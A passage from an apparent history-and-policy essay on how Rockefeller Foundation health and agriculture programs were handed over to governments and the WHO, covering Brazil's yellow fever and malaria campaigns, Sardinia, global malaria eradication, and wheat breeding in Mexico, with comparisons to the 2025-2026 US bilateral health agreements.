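Portugal illustrates how this was supposed to work. In 1936 the country had almost nowhere to train nurses, and the foundation had agreed to help, starting modestly with fellowships. It wanted health staff to work full time and be paid enough that they would not need a second job. Maria Palmira Tito de Morais, an admiral's daughter who had studied mostly at home, persuaded her father to ask for a fellowship and trained in the United States until 1939. The foundation expected the Portuguese nurses to pass on their training at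 two Lisbon institutions, a health center opened in 1939 and a nursing school opened in 1940.

The foundation supported Tito de Morais again from 1958 to 1961. By then it hoped to employ her, and it clashed with the WHO over her services. Batista concludes that paying for her education did not give the foundation control over her career. The qualifications that prepared her to build up nursing in Portugal also made her attractive to an international employer. A government that counts on returning fellows to run its health service also risks losing them, particularly if it pays less than competing employers.

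### The US health agreements of 2025–2026

The US government is now trying something similar on a much larger scale. After dissolving its aid agency, USAID, and withdrawing from the WHO, the Trump administration began signing health agreements with individual countries under its 2025 America First Global Health Strategy. By November 19, 2026, 36 countries had signed, according to the online magazine Think Global Health. The agreements total at least $26.7 billion between 2026 and 2030, excluding Vietnam's, whose financial terms are not public. Recipient governments have promised about 40 percent of that total.

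In all twenty texts that give annual amounts for both sides, the recipient's contribution rises above its 2025 level and the US contribution falls. Botswana has promised 78 percent of its package and Nigeria 59 percent, while eleven others have each promised less than a quarter. The strategy's goal was for most countries to become fully self-reliant through the agreements, and commitments this small fall well short of that. The timing of payments also varies. Rwanda is due to pay 88 percent of its $70.6 million in the last two years of its agreement, so nobody will know until then whether it can.

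The main difference from a Rockefeller contract is that total spending often shrinks. In the invented example, the health unit has $10,000 to spend every year, whoever pays. According to Think Global Health, combined spending in eleven of the countries would fall by an average of nearly 19 percent by 2030, even if both sides pay everything they promised.

The campaign groups Public Citizen and Partners In Health reached a similar conclusion from 18 of the agreements. Their analysis, which appears in Health Policy Watch's *United States to Cut Health Funding to 18 Countries 59% by 2030*, compares promised US funding with its level before 2025. In 11 of the 18 countries, the country's own contributions over five years do not make up for the US cuts. Malawi would need new money equal to 56 percent of its entire health spending to meet its average annual commitment.

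Some agreements also penalize a government that pays too little. If Kenya, Ethiopia, Mozambique, Cameroon or Malawi falls short, the US will withhold a dollar for every missing dollar, so the health programs lose two. For Uganda and Ivory Coast, the US will withhold two dollars for every missing dollar, so the programs lose three. The threat gives a finance ministry a strong reason to pay if it has the money, but if it doesn't, the penalty hurts patients, who could not have prevented the shortfall.

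Kenya's recent experience suggests that a larger government budget may not be enough either. Its county governments raised their health allocations by 11.7 percent in the 2025/26 financial year (Njaaga 2026, *How counties are battling a health worker crisis despite higher funding*). But the county health workforce had fallen from 149,447 to 98,907 in the previous financial year, a drop of about a third, though the article gives it as 26 percent. About 41,000 of the workers who left had worked in US-funded programs, 28,600 of them as frontline staff. The transfer of a large teaching hospital to the national government explains some of the remaining loss.

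Njaaga does not attribute these departures to the new agreement, but they show what can happen when outside support for staff ends before a government has taken over their salaries. Kenya's counties had to recruit replacements after the workers had left, whereas under a declining-share contract a nurse stays in her job while the government pays a growing part of her wages. Kenya has promised that by the end of the agreement it will be paying $135 million a year more than in 2026, but Public Citizen and Partners In Health still expect the country to have fewer health workers in 2030.

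## Yellow fever and malaria services handed to Brazil

Brazil is the clearest case of a state taking over a running Rockefeller service. The foundation's staff and Brazilian officials ran yellow fever control together from 1929 until around 1939, when the government took over the service with inspections still under way. A second joint service began in 1939 to fight an African malaria mosquito and closed in 1942 because it had finished its job.

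### Yellow fever returns to Rio

Yellow fever is a viral disease that attacks the liver. In towns, the mosquito *Aedes aegypti* carries it from person to person and breeds in the water people store at home. In 1916 the foundation set up a commission to eradicate the disease worldwide, according to *Exploiting the Legacy of the Arbovirus Hunters*. Specialists at the time believed that only humans harbored the virus, and that only large towns could provide the steady supply of people without immunity that it needed. They therefore expected that controlling the mosquitoes in these "key centers" would make the disease die out elsewhere by itself.

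The plan seemed close to success in 1927. Scattered cases were reported in Brazil's rural northeast that autumn, according to the US National Library of Medicine's *Fighting Yellow Fever and Malaria in Brazil, 1928-1942*, but Michael Connor, who headed the foundation's commission, rejected the diagnoses. In January 1928 he said he could consider the western hemisphere free of yellow fever if no new cases appeared by March. New cases appeared in March, and liver tissue from one of the dead confirmed the disease. In May yellow fever broke out in Rio de Janeiro, which had been free of it for 20 years.

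The government and the foundation combined their teams in the Cooperative Yellow Fever Service early in 1929. Fred Soper of the IHD became its director in 1930.

### Checking the inspectors

Soper reorganized the service between 1930 and 1934. Inspectors went from house to house looking for larvae and adult mosquitoes, and routinely oiled water containers to suffocate larvae. They kept detailed records in a uniform format, and supervisors checked their work. Searching for both larvae and adults made careless work easier to catch, because adults in a house suggested a breeding place nearby even if the inspector had recorded none. Soper put the procedures into a manual, which became a model for later malaria campaigns.

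He was just as strict about diagnoses. Whenever someone died of suspected yellow fever, the service took a liver sample from the body and sent it to a new laboratory. The pathologist Henrique da Rocha Lima had described the disease's characteristic liver damage in 1912, but epidemiologists had paid little attention. Within two years the samples revealed yellow fever in the countryside of several states.

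The yellow fever service needed legal powers to search homes, pour oil into stored water and take tissue samples from the dead. In 1931 it still worked under different rules in each state. Soper recalls in *Paris Green in the Eradication of Anopheles Gambiae* (1966) that by 1938 a special national regulation gave it enough authority to control mosquitoes throughout Brazil. President Getúlio Vargas, who came to power in the revolution of 1930 and ruled as a dictator from 1937, could impose such rules by decree.

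### Jungle yellow fever

By 1932 the service had yellow fever under control in the northeast, and its staff were cautiously hopeful about eradication. But isolated epidemics also broke out where inspectors could find no *Aedes aegypti*. By 1935 investigators had established that monkeys in the forest could carry the virus and that other mosquitoes could pass it to people. The service collected tens of thousands of animal specimens during these years, according to *Preserve a Voucher Specimen!*, a paper on museum collections.

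This ended the hope of eradicating the disease, because inspectors could not clear the virus from the forests. Soper could still try to eradicate the mosquito *Aedes aegypti*. If a town had none, someone who caught yellow fever in the forest could come home without starting an epidemic. From 1932 the service cleared the mosquito from port cities, and then from suburbs, smaller towns and some rural areas.

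The discovery also meant that the government would take over a permanent duty to keep towns free of the mosquito, rather than the large but temporary expense of eradicating the disease. Brazil did eventually eliminate *Aedes aegypti*, but only for a few decades. Because the IHD's rule was that its aid must be temporary, the permanent work belonged to the state.

### The vaccine

People who lived or worked near the forest needed a vaccine instead. The foundation's New York laboratory had developed one, a weakened strain of the virus called 17D, which reached Brazil in 1937. The foundation's laboratory in Rio also made the vaccine, and the cooperative service vaccinated more than 800,000 Brazilians in 1938 alone.

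Early batches of the yellow fever vaccine contained human blood serum, which kept the virus stable, and some donors carried what is now called hepatitis B. Jaundice appeared first among vaccinated people in Brazil, and the Rio laboratory made its vaccine safer by dropping the serum in 1940. The New York laboratory kept using serum until 1942, when about 50,000 US soldiers fell ill with hepatitis after being vaccinated.

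The Oswaldo Cruz Institute, the government's research institute in Rio, took over production of the yellow fever vaccine around 1950 and still makes it. This was a more complete transfer than a training fellowship or a manual could be, because Brazil no longer depended on New York for its supply.

### A first handover that failed

In March 1930 Raymond Shannon, an IHD entomologist, found *Anopheles gambiae* breeding near the port of Natal in northeastern Brazil. This African mosquito spreads malaria exceptionally well because it breeds in small sunlit pools near houses and feeds on people indoors. It had probably crossed from Dakar on a French mail ship or aircraft. In April Soper visited 40 houses in Natal and found someone ill in almost every one. In some families everyone was too sick to cook, so the health department handed out food as well as quinine.

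The mosquito then occupied less than one square kilometer. Soper wanted the state governor to open a dike and flood the breeding places with salt water, but the governor refused. The federal government did not want to press the governor in an election year, and Soper's superior in New York told him to leave the problem to the Brazilians.

After a worse outbreak in 1931, the yellow fever service agreed to six months of emergency work. Its men spread Paris green, the arsenic compound Hackett had used in Italy. A state service with a special federal budget took over on October 14, 1931, and continued until the money ran out the following April. By then the mosquito had disappeared from Natal.

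The transfer looks successful in that a public body took charge on the agreed date and finished the work in the city. But the mosquito had already turned up 180 kilometers away in June 1931, and nobody organized a drive to clear it from the interior. Soper later said his own pessimism was one reason, since he had decided by July that eradication was no longer possible.

### The campaign against *Anopheles gambiae*

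Drought slowed the mosquito's spread for several years, but in 1937 it reached wetter river valleys, and in 1938 it caused an epidemic in the states of Ceará and Rio Grande do Norte. The size of the epidemic is uncertain. *A historical perspective on malaria control in Brazil* (Griffing, Tauil and colleagues, 2015) gives 150,000 cases and 14,000 deaths over eight months, but also repeats an estimate of 40,000 infections and more than 20,000 deaths. The first estimate implies that about 9 percent of those infected died, and the second that more than half did. The second is hard to believe, since another review, *Malaria in Brazil*, gives a fatality rate of 13 percent.

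The federal government created an emergency malaria service that August. In November Soper toured the region with its director, Manoel Ferreira, and other Brazilian doctors, and then negotiated with Barros Barreto, the head of the national health department. Soper described the terms to the IHD's director, Wilbur Sawyer, in *Letter from Dr. Soper to Dr. Sawyer* (1938). The new service would cost about $350,000 in 1939, of which the foundation would pay $100,000. It would fight only *gambiae*, so that places with ordinary malaria could not demand its help, and it would not be responsible for treating the sick. Barros Barreto objected to leaving out treatment, and they agreed that field staff would distribute quinine.

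Vargas created the Malaria Service of the Northeast by decree in January 1939, with Soper in charge. According to Griffing and colleagues, the foundation was willing to pay 20 percent of the cost if it had direct control. That year Brazil provided $500,000 and the foundation $100,000, about 17 percent of the total. Brazil let the foundation manage the work and, unlike a government with a declining-share contract, paid most of the cost from the first year.

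That July, Soper (1939) asked for at least $1 million for the following year. He thought Brazil would probably provide all or almost all of it, but he doubted that the foundation could justify running a program in which it had only a 10 percent interest, so he wanted New York to pay a larger share. The foundation contributed $230,000 in 1940. If Soper was right about Brazil's willingness to pay, that money did more to keep the foundation in charge than to make the campaign affordable.

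Estimates of the infested area also differ. Griffing and colleagues give 12,000 square miles (about 31,000 square kilometers) at the start of 1939. *Tackling the unfolding Anopheles stephensi crisis in Africa*, a paper on a more recent mosquito invasion, gives 54,000 square kilometers. The service had a staff of 2,000 by July 1939 and, according to Griffing and colleagues, eventually grew to 70 physicians and 4,000 guards.

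Key staff and equipment came from the yellow fever service. The work began as the rainy season was starting, and the usual methods of malaria control failed. Soper's team had bought thousands of sacks to carry Paris green mixed with dust before working out where to get the dust or how to move it. Then Barber, a visiting expert, showed them that an inspector could mix the poison with soil or sand on the spot and throw it by hand. From June 1939 each inspector could work on foot for days with a pail, a measuring spoon, some Paris green and a hammock.

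The service mapped the area from the air to find every pool. It kept a ten-mile-wide belt around the infested zone clear of breeding places and fumigated cars and trains leaving the area. At least one car avoided fumigation by taking a back road and carried the mosquito miles into clean territory. Even so, the number of people the service treated for malaria fell from 30,000 in January 1940 to 400 in September.

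Inspectors found the last *gambiae* larvae on November 14, 1940. Mosquitoes could still be breeding undetected, so the service searched for another 18 months, inside the infested area and far beyond it, before disbanding at the end of June 1942. The hookworm commission had never made a comparable check. In 1943 live *gambiae* arrived on aircraft from Africa, and mosquitoes turned up in houses near Natal's airport. The government asked a foundation specialist to survey the old area again, and he recommended stricter spraying of planes.

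The campaign had some luck. The long dry season left the mosquito few places to breed, and tests on museum specimens have since shown that the invader was *Anopheles arabiensis*, a closely related species that prefers dry country. Griffing and colleagues note that it might never have been able to invade the wetter regions around the northeast. Soper, who had no way of knowing this, had warned that it threatened the whole continent. The campaign's benefit to Ceará and its neighbor is well established, but it may have done much less for the rest of the Americas than he believed.

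### What Brazil took over

In November 1938 Soper expected to return the yellow fever service to the government in mid-1939. Some histories date the transfer to that year, but *The organization of permanent nation-wide anti-Aedes aegypti measures in Brazil* (Soper, Wilson and colleagues, 1943) dates the joint service from 1929 to 1940. The government ran it from then on as the National Yellow Fever Service.

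The foundation had already been spending less on yellow fever in Brazil. The work cost $515,000 in 1924 and more than $300,000 in both 1932 and 1933, but Soper requested $150,000 for 1939. Sawyer had also assured him that the New York office's reason for wanting the transfer was not to cut total spending on health in Brazil. This left room in the budget for the *gambiae* campaign, so the foundation could give up the yellow fever service and keep working in Brazil.

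There was no malaria service to hand over, because the Malaria Service of the Northeast had closed. The National Malaria Service, which Brazil had created in 1941, faced a much larger problem. The country had four to six million malaria cases a year in the 1940s, nearly all spread by native mosquitoes.

In 1903 the Brazilian scientist Adolpho Lutz blamed malaria in the southern hills on a mosquito that breeds in bromeliads, plants that hold water between their leaves. Nelson Davis of the Rockefeller Foundation considered this explanation for an outbreak in 1925 and rejected it. Brazil's new national service had 20 million bromeliads destroyed around the city of Florianópolis between 1944 and 1947, and malaria there disappeared. By 1950 it ran malaria control everywhere in Brazil except the state of São Paulo. By 1960 the country recorded only about 36,900 cases, though much of this progress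 depended on the insecticide DDT, which Soper's campaign had not had.

### Why the transfer worked, and the objections

A strong central government helped a great deal. From 1925 to 1929 the foundation had run malaria control in the lowlands near Rio. It sought money from municipalities while public finances were moving to higher levels of government. Cases fell, but maintenance broke down because the municipalities lost interest. Under Vargas, Soper could deal with one government that had money and, as he told Sawyer, was used to letting the foundation work "with a free hand".

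The yellow fever service could be handed over even though it had no prospect of finishing its task, because after ten years its work was routine and its large Brazilian staff knew how to do it. The *gambiae* campaign did finish its task, so it left no service to transfer.

Egypt's experience suggests how much the staff mattered. *Anopheles gambiae* invaded in 1942, and in 1943 Soper left the health authorities a copy of the Brazilian manual. They used it to divide up the infested area and put enough people in the field, but they kept using oil instead of Paris green. A Royal Commission estimated that malaria killed 130,000 people in two years. Foundation staff joined the campaign in July 1944 and switched it to Paris green, and the last *gambiae* was found seven months later. This is Soper's own account and it favors his methods, but it is a reasonable warning against expecting a manual to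 replace experienced people.

Packard and Gadehla (1997), in *A land filled with mosquitoes*, argue that Soper's achievement needs re-examination, though they accept that the campaign revived faith in attacking mosquitoes and prepared the way for the postwar eradication programs. Brazil also had more expertise than the usual story of a demonstration implies. Oswaldo Cruz had led a successful campaign against yellow fever in Rio decades earlier, and in late 1938 Ferreira's service was already running experiments on *gambiae* at a laboratory in Natal. But Ferreira planned to study the problem for a year before starting control work, so Soper's involvement probably saved time.

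Another objection is that the service relied on coercion. Evandro Chagas, a Brazilian scientist who tested insecticides and drugs inside the campaign area, complained in 1940 that it kept discipline through fear and lies. He was not neutral, because he was angry that its inspectors had disrupted his experiments. But his complaint fits a service whose director valued men "accustomed to working under discipline" and whose authority came from a dictator.

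The campaign's narrow purpose is harder to defend as a model for public health. Soper refused in advance to take responsibility for ordinary malaria, which affected far more Brazilians than *gambiae* did. In an emergency this was a sensible use of a limited staff, and a broader service might have let the mosquito escape again. But it also made success much easier, because the service could finish its task and close while millions of people were still catching malaria every year.

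## What the World Health Organization inherited

Brazil took over a yellow fever service complete with its inspectors and daily routine. The WHO copied and inherited parts of the Rockefeller Foundation's work, but for the most part nobody handed it a program, even though the foundation closed the IHD just three years after the WHO began work in 1948. According to WHO's *The Rockefeller Foundation*, a page on the agency's website, the WHO "replicated" the foundation's health campaigns. Birn and Richter write that it inherited the foundation's personnel, fellows, practices and equipment.

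### The League's health body

The League of Nations, founded after the First World War, had a Health Organisation that worked to control the spread of disease and studied nutrition, housing and rural hygiene. The United States never joined the League, but *Health and the Chronology of Global Governance* describes Rockefeller Foundation funding as crucial to the League's health work. Lion Murard and Patrick Zylberman, reviewing Farley's *To Cast Out Disease* (2004), put the IHD's share at 30 to 40 percent. Birn and Richter add that the Health Organisation partly followed the IHD's model and shared many of its experts.

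The Rockefeller Foundation was paying an intergovernmental agency's bills, so the agency depended on a private American donor. This reverses the usual story, in which a public body takes over a foundation's bills.

The Second World War brought the League's health work almost to a halt. When the Allied nations met in April 1945 to set up the United Nations, they did not at first discuss a health agency. The Brazilian and Chinese delegations proposed merging the existing international health organizations into one, according to *Between art and information*, a history of the WHO's publicity. The foundation was only an observer at the 1946 conference where governments signed the WHO's constitution. Governments created the WHO, and the US government became a key funder, so it needed the foundation's money much less than the League's health organization had.

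### Why the IHD closed

In the spring of 1950 the foundation appointed a commission of 22 people to review the IHD. The foundation's president, Chester Barnard, described the results in its *Annual Report* (1951). All but one of the members held or had held an official position with the foundation, so the foundation was largely reviewing itself. After a year's study, the foundation merged the IHD with its Medical Sciences division, which supported medical research, especially in psychiatry. The new Division of Medicine and Public Health began work on May 1, 1951.

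Competition from larger agencies, which Matysiak mentions, certainly mattered, and the foundation acknowledged in its annual report that many other bodies now worked on human welfare. But it had also lost some faith in demonstrations. It wanted the new division to clarify basic principles instead of continuing "the demonstration of finished technologies", because it thought such technologies applied only in the economic and cultural setting they came from. It had also concluded that governments often needed trained staff more than money, and it put professional education first in the new program.

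Doubts about the IHD went back to at least 1926, when Selskar Gunn, one of the foundation's own officers, wrote in a letter quoted by Murard and Zylberman that the foundation's public health work would not suffer if the division disbanded.

The merger did not immediately reduce spending on health. The two old divisions received a total of $3.57 million in 1950, and the merged division of medicine and public health received $3.80 million in 1951. Over the same year, the appropriation for natural sciences and agriculture rose from $2.09 million to $3.68 million, and that for social sciences more than doubled. The trustees put most of the additional money into fields other than health, as one would expect if they thought other donors would now pay for health.

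The trustees explicitly applied this reasoning to biology. When the foundation began concentrating on that field in the early 1930s, universities had few outside sources of money for it. By 1951 outside funding for basic biological research had reached about $25 million a year, 10 to 12 times the earlier amount, so they decided to cut back in the United States and spend more on agriculture.

### What moved

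Barnard's account of the reorganization describes a merger within the foundation and mentions no agreement to transfer anything to the WHO. The staff of the old divisions moved to the new one, which employed 50 people at the start of 1952. In 1951 it had staff in 15 countries, including India, Iran, Brazil and Egypt. Barnard named two people who resigned from the health staff that year. Henry Kumm, a yellow fever specialist, went to an American polio charity, and a nurse who had worked in India took a job in the United States.

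National agencies took over some of the foundation's field programs. In Mexico, the Rockefeller Foundation was ending about 30 years of joint work on disease control and health services, and agencies of the health ministry were preparing to take responsibility for it. The WHO had no part in this transfer, which resembled the one in Brazil.

The WHO acquired the foundation's people one at a time. Soper had moved to the Pan American Sanitary Bureau four years before the IHD closed. Paul Russell could advise the WHO without leaving the foundation. He was on the staff of the foundation's new division in 1951 and lectured to a WHO malaria course in Lagos, Nigeria, in 1952. The two organizations also competed for staff, as in their dispute over the Portuguese nurse Maria Palmira Tito de Morais.

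Historians agree that these people mattered but disagree about what they brought with them. Farley thought the IHD's archives showed an organization "with its sights fixed on narrow medical concerns". According to the synopsis of his book on the website of the bookseller Powell's, former IHD members had considerable influence on the WHO's development. Farley rejects the view that the IHD served as an advance guard for American capitalism. Birn and Richter are closer to that view, arguing that the campaigns prepared large regions for foreign investment.

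Murard and Zylberman object that Farley relied on the foundation's papers alone and never mentions the League's health body. They also argue that Rose fought parasites to educate the public, and that the IHD kept encouraging permanent health agencies after him. The American county health departments are evidence for this last point. If they are right, the WHO inherited the IHD's work selectively. The IHD had helped build general health services as well as running campaigns against single diseases, but the campaigns shaped the WHO's best-known early programs.

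Birn's *Backstage* (2014), a history of relations between the two organizations, argues that the Cold War entrenched the foundation's disease-control approach at the WHO because powerful governments liked it. On this account, the WHO followed the approach more closely even as the foundation's everyday influence there shrank between the 1940s and the 1960s. The Cold War also held back the foundation's smaller efforts in social medicine, which treats poverty, housing and working conditions as causes of illness.

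This makes it hard to say how much the IHD itself was responsible. Soper had built on the work of William Gorgas, the American army doctor who fought yellow fever and malaria in Cuba and Panama in the early 1900s, before the foundation existed. Any health agency would also have been tempted to spray DDT on a large scale after 1945. The IHD's distinctive contribution was probably the ambition to eradicate a disease or its carrier. The historian Nancy Stepan, writing on Rorotoko, calls Soper the "arch-eradicationist of his day" and credits him with popularizing the idea.

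### Sardinia: malaria ends, the mosquito survives

The foundation and the Italian government used Sardinia to test whether a campaign could eradicate a malaria mosquito that had lived in an area for centuries. Soper's campaign in Brazil had removed a recent invader, but *Anopheles labranchiae* was native to Sardinia and had adapted to every kind of habitat on the island.

Italy had opened a school near Rome to train malaria workers in 1918, according to *Short History of Malaria and Its Eradication in Italy*. In October 1945 the IHD agreed to direct the technical side of the Sardinian campaign, and a special Italian agency was in place the following April. The campaign cost $12 million over four and a half years. The money came first from the United Nations relief administration and later from the US agency that ran the Marshall Plan. As in Brazil, the foundation supplied direction more than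 money. It contributed $389,411, or about 3 percent of the cost, and the services of several staff members.

The agency mapped the whole island and divided it into sections of about 4.5 square kilometers. Each year its crews alternated between spraying DDT inside buildings, where it kept killing mosquitoes that landed on the walls, and putting it in water to kill larvae. They used helicopters, boats, fog machines and more than 250 former army vehicles, and reclaimed about 30,000 hectares of swamp.

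By 1951 malaria had almost disappeared from the island. But in 1950 inspectors had found 1,379 *labranchiae* specimens in more than 2.2 million searches for larvae. That is only about one for every 1,600 searches, but it was enough for the species to recover.

Malaria can disappear while the mosquitoes that carry it remain, because the parasite needs time to develop inside them. After biting an infected person, a mosquito must live for roughly ten days before it can infect anyone else. If 90 percent of mosquitoes survive each day, about 35 percent live that long. If spraying cuts daily survival to 70 percent, fewer than 3 percent do. Spraying can therefore stop nearly all transmission even where plenty of mosquitoes still hatch.

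Italy's national government then gave up on eradicating the mosquito and included Sardinia in its ordinary house-spraying program. The regional government decided to keep trying and hired former campaign staff to do it. Sardinia also set up a regional public health organization to protect what the campaign had achieved, with a foundation grant of $5,170 to pay for advice. Rose had always wanted campaigns to leave behind a permanent health agency like this one, but Sardinia's was created only after the $12 million was spent.

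### The worldwide malaria program

In 1955 the WHO's member states adopted a program to eradicate malaria. The Rockefeller Archive Center singles it out as an example of the IHD's influence. Its target was the parasite, and the mosquito could survive, as it had in Sardinia. Each country was to go through four stages:

1. Preparation: survey the malarial areas, map the houses and train staff.
2. Attack: spray the inside walls of every house in those areas for several years, until transmission stops.
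3. Consolidation: stop general spraying, test people with fevers, and treat the remaining cases before they can spread.
4. Maintenance: rely on ordinary health services to catch any case that arrives from elsewhere.

The US government was the largest outside donor, but affected countries paid for much of their own spraying. The plan depended on speed, because mosquitoes could become resistant to DDT and donors could lose interest.

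The results varied by region. Malaria disappeared from Europe and parts of the Americas, mostly in places with temperate climates, relatively good health services, or both. Parts of Asia made great progress and then lost much of it. Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, recorded 17 cases in 1963 but more than half a million in an epidemic at the end of the decade. India's cases fell steeply and then climbed back into the millions by the mid-1970s. Apart from pilot projects, the program left out most of sub-Saharan Africa, where transmission was most intense. In 1969 the WHO's member states abandoned the worldwide timetable and accepted that many countries would have to control malaria indefinitely.

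The foundation's field trials had already shown how much the results of spraying depended on local conditions. In two villages in the Mexican state of Morelos, five years of annual spraying reduced malaria by an estimated 75 to 90 percent. In the semidesert of southern Lower California, spraying worked faster and better, probably because mosquitoes there had to shelter indoors to survive. The wall surface also mattered, since DDT stayed active for up to 24 months in one sprayed house in Morelos but could lose its effect within weeks on mud surfaces in some other places. In Mysore, in southern India, the main obstacle was the shortage and high price of DDT and its solvents.

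A reduction of 75 to 90 percent is an excellent result for a program that will continue, but a failure for one that must reach zero before it can stop spraying. Near Mexico City, crews sprayed 5,421 houses in 1949 for about $3,000, or 55 cents a house. The foundation recommended spraying again two years later and after that only where new cases appeared. This plan was cheap and sensible, but it depended on someone always being there to notice new cases.

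A temporary force of sprayers could carry out the attack on malaria, but the last two stages of the WHO's program assumed that countries had clinics and laboratories to find the remaining infections, and many poor countries did not have them. Single-disease campaigns ran separately from general health services, so they could reduce malaria for years without building much of what they would need at the end. Rose had hoped in 1909 that a campaign would create permanent health departments, but the WHO's malaria program often needed those departments to exist already.

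### Did malaria control raise incomes?

An effort that missed its target may still have left people better off. In 2010, Bleakley followed his hookworm study with one on malaria, covering the southern United States in the 1920s and Brazil, Colombia and Mexico in the 1950s. He again asked whether people born in the worst-affected places caught up with others as adults after childhood infection fell there. In the early American data, people born in Mississippi earned about 10 percent less than those born in Wyoming.

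Roodman also reanalyzed this study, in GiveWell's *Revisiting the evidence on malaria eradication in the Americas*. He published his analysis plan before touching the data, and this time he had much of Bleakley's own data. He again looked for a bend in the trend of adult income, starting with the first children young enough to benefit from the campaign. In the table, a low p-value is evidence of a real bend.

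| Country | When Bleakley dates the campaign | p-value for the first bend |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 1957 | 0.00 |
| Colombia | 1957 | 0.00 |
| Mexico | 1957 | 0.07 |
| United States | 1920 | 0.39 |

Income in malarial areas of the three Latin American countries began to catch up at about the time Bleakley's theory predicts. In the United States, the catch-up began too early. Roodman suggests that malaria may have continued to affect earnings into people's twenties, which would make the expected date earlier, or that something else caused the South's progress. The evidence on literacy and years of schooling was mixed, and in Mexico the trend shifted in the opposite direction from the one predicted. Roodman is substantially more confident that eradicating malaria raised incomes than that eradicating hookworm did.

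This is the best evidence that a large campaign of this kind made people richer, but the WHO and the foundation can claim only part of the credit. Brazil's national service had greatly reduced malaria before 1957, and Mexico had sprayed some areas with DDT in the 1940s. Like the hookworm study, this one measures how much disease a place had before the campaign, so it cannot separate the work of different agencies. It covers only four countries, all in the Americas, so it offers no estimate for Ceylon or India, where malaria came back, or for Africa, most of which the program never tried to clear.

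### Alma-Ata and the answer from smallpox

By the 1970s many WHO member states, especially newly independent countries outside both Cold War blocs, wanted a different approach. In 1978 the WHO and UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, held a conference at Alma-Ata in the Soviet Union. Its declaration called inequality in health "politically, socially and economically unacceptable". The conference asked governments to provide primary health care, meaning basic services that treat and prevent many illnesses together and address the living conditions that cause them. Halfdan Mahler, who directed the WHO from 1973 to 1988, led the change.

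Birn and Richter use this history to criticize the foundation for preferring targets it could count and diseases with a quick technical remedy, and for rarely addressing bigger killers such as infant diarrhea and tuberculosis. The criticism is fair for diarrhea, whose prevention required clean water and sanitation, but too strong for tuberculosis, which was one of the IHD's four main targets and the subject of a long campaign in France.

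The foundation's own position had shifted back and forth. According to the WHO's website, the foundation moved away from single-disease campaigns in the 1970s, but the annual report shows that it was already questioning finished technologies in 1951. In 1978, the year of Alma-Ata, the foundation started a new program on neglected tropical diseases.

Smallpox is a powerful example for defenders of narrow campaigns. It was the first human disease to be eradicated, and by 1980 the WHO could take substantial credit for ending it. Theodore Brown, who co-wrote a history of the WHO, told the University of Rochester that this was "a shining moment of international cooperation". In a 2005 speech to the WHO's member states, Bill Gates argued that the world had not needed to eliminate poverty before eliminating smallpox, and did not need to before reducing malaria.

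Gates is right that a campaign can succeed in very poor countries. Birn and Richter reply that he makes a complex problem look simple, and the biology of smallpox and malaria supports their criticism on eradication. Smallpox lived only in humans, caused a rash that health workers could recognize on sight, and could be prevented for years with one dose of a cheap vaccine. Malaria can persist in people who feel well, can be reintroduced by a single infected mosquito, and had no vaccine during the WHO's program. The success against smallpox shows that a single-disease campaign can eradicate a disease with the right features, but it is much weaker evidence on whether a government should use one against a disease that lacks them.

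The smallpox campaign is also a doubtful example of the foundation's influence. The WHO lists the campaign among the programs that replicated Rockefeller work, but smallpox was not one of the IHD's main targets, and the Soviet Union proposed eradicating it in 1958. The WHO may have learned how to organize a campaign from the foundation, and it may also have learned from the failure of the malaria program.

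## Wheat in Mexico, rice in the Philippines, and the evidence on yields and famine

The foundation's crop scientists could measure their results more easily than its doctors could, because anyone who planted a new wheat next to the old kind could weigh the two harvests within months. But a comparison in one field can't show whether a whole country will eat better or grow richer. Economists took decades to estimate those effects, and historians still dispute them.

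### Breeding wheat in Mexico

Mexico was importing about half its wheat when the program began in 1943. The scientists' first target was rust, a fungal disease that can ruin a harvest. They crossed rust-resistant varieties with high-yielding ones, grew thousands of offspring, and kept the few plants that had both qualities. They had to repeat the selection over many generations until the offspring were uniform, which could take a decade with one harvest a year.

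Norman Borlaug, who joined in 1944, sped the work up by growing two generations a year. His team grew a winter crop in the irrigated Yaqui Valley in the northwest, near sea level, and took the best seed to the highlands near Mexico City for a summer crop. The method also happened to select plants that could grow in very different places, because day length, soil and diseases differed between the two sites. This is partly why wheat from Mexico could later thrive in Punjab.

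In *Two Blades of Grass*, Gollin, Hansen and Wingender (2021) date the first rust-resistant variety to 1948 and show Mexican wheat yields rising from the 1950s. By 1956 the country grew all the wheat it needed. Average yields rose from about three-quarters of a ton per hectare in the 1940s to about three tons around 1970. The new seed explains only part of this increase, because the government was also building dams and canals in the northwest, where large commercial farms grew much of the new wheat. Maize, the staple of small farmers who depended on rain, improved more slowly.

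### Why a short stem helps

Fertilizer makes traditional wheat grow taller and heavier. Past a certain dose, the stem can't hold up the ear, so the plant falls over and rots or becomes hard to harvest. Farmers call this lodging, and it limited how much fertilizer was worth buying.

The solution came from short Japanese wheats, which the American breeder Orville Vogel began crossing in 1949. According to *The Green Revolution at the End of the Twentieth Century* (Evenson and Gollin, 2001), the Mexican program received this material in 1953. Borlaug's team used it to breed "semi-dwarf" varieties, whose short, stiff stems stayed upright under a heavy ear. These varieties also put more of their growth into grain and less into straw.

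Some invented but realistic numbers show how the two effects combine. Suppose a hectare of tall wheat and a hectare of short wheat each produce 10 tons of plant matter, and that grain makes up 30 percent of the tall crop and 45 percent of the short one. The tall wheat yields 3 tons of grain and the short wheat yields 4.5 tons. If fertilizer raises the plant matter to 15 tons per hectare, the short wheat yields 6.75 tons. The tall wheat would yield 4.5 tons if it stayed upright, but it would probably fall over.

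The short wheat therefore raised yields most where farmers had fertilizer and enough water for the plants to use it. A farmer with neither had much less reason to switch to it.

### Mexico takes over its own program

The foundation worked through the Office of Special Studies, a joint office inside Mexico's agriculture ministry. Around 1960 the government merged this office with its own older research institute to form a national institute called INIA. By then the program had trained enough Mexican agronomists to staff the new institute. Mexico took over a working organization with experienced people, as Brazil had with its yellow fever service.

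But Mexico took over only the research that served Mexico. The foundation kept its international work on wheat and maize, which became CIMMYT. The first handover worked because Mexico both paid for the research and benefited from it. A Mexican finance minister could justify paying to protect Mexican wheat from rust, but would have had trouble explaining why Mexican taxpayers should fund wheat breeding for Pakistan.

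### IRRI and the rice called IR8

The Ford Foundation paid to build IRRI at Los Baños in the Philippines, and the Rockefeller Foundation provided scientific leadership and paid much of the running cost. IRRI's breeders could build on earlier work. Japan had been improving its own type of rice for decades, breeders in Taiwan had combined some features of Japanese rice with those of tropical rice in the 1930s, and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization had supported similar crosses in the 1950s.

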